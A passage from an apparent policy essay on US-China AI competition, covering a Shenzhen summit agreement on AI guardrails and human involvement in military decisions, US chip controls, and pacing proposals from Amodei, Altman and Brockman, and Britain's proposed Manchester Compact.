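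The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but not what the term means. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

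The understanding on military decisions, which addresses Scharre's "arms race in speed", is the part that most clearly assumes each side reacts to the other. If both keep humans involved, neither has to hand decisions over to machines to keep up. But an army could change its software in secret, and without a way to check, each side would have to trust the other. Pacing has the same weakness when models can be hidden.

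Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips. Discussing shared risks while trying to slow a rival is consistent if American officials expect China to build AI regardless of what the United States does. Doing both is riskier if China reacts to American actions, because Chinese officials could take the controls as a reason to build more and to distrust the talks.

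### What the pacing proposals assume

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for companies to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. They also describe an open letter, with more than 1,300 signatories, that asked the US government to back international work on tools for pacing AI development. The executives' support suggests that American companies see themselves as reacting to one another, and that each might accept limits that also applied to its competitors. Critics have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

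Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation in November that would put evaluators inside the leading companies, let the government block risky training, and require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The evaluators would shorten the delay that makes secret racing attractive. The plan treats domestic rivalry as the problem that national law can solve, and the short wait limits what a rival abroad could gain. If Chinese developers kept their pace and copied nothing, one 90-day wait would use up three months of the American lead of about seven months, and three waits would use up all of it. If they depend heavily on American advances, the lead would shrink much less.

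OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different arrangement on 30 November. The Next Web reported that they want AI laboratories to agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. This treats the laboratories as players in a stag hunt, each willing to wait if the others do. The arrangement needs a measure that everyone trusts. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, but Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected that companies could easily game it. Chinese laboratories would also have to join, unless they mostly follow American ones or are so far behind that the limit would not affect them for years.

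Britain's proposed Manchester Compact starts with governments instead of companies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and plans to pursue the compact during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. If technical advances and customer demand are driving AI development in both the United States and China, an agreement among many countries would suit the problem better than a bilateral deal, because those pressures reach all of them. If the two countries are mainly reacting to each other, the compact would do less unless both signed it and accepted the checks. Disclosure and independent checks would still be useful, since they could provide some of the evidence each country would need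 before trusting the other to slow down.
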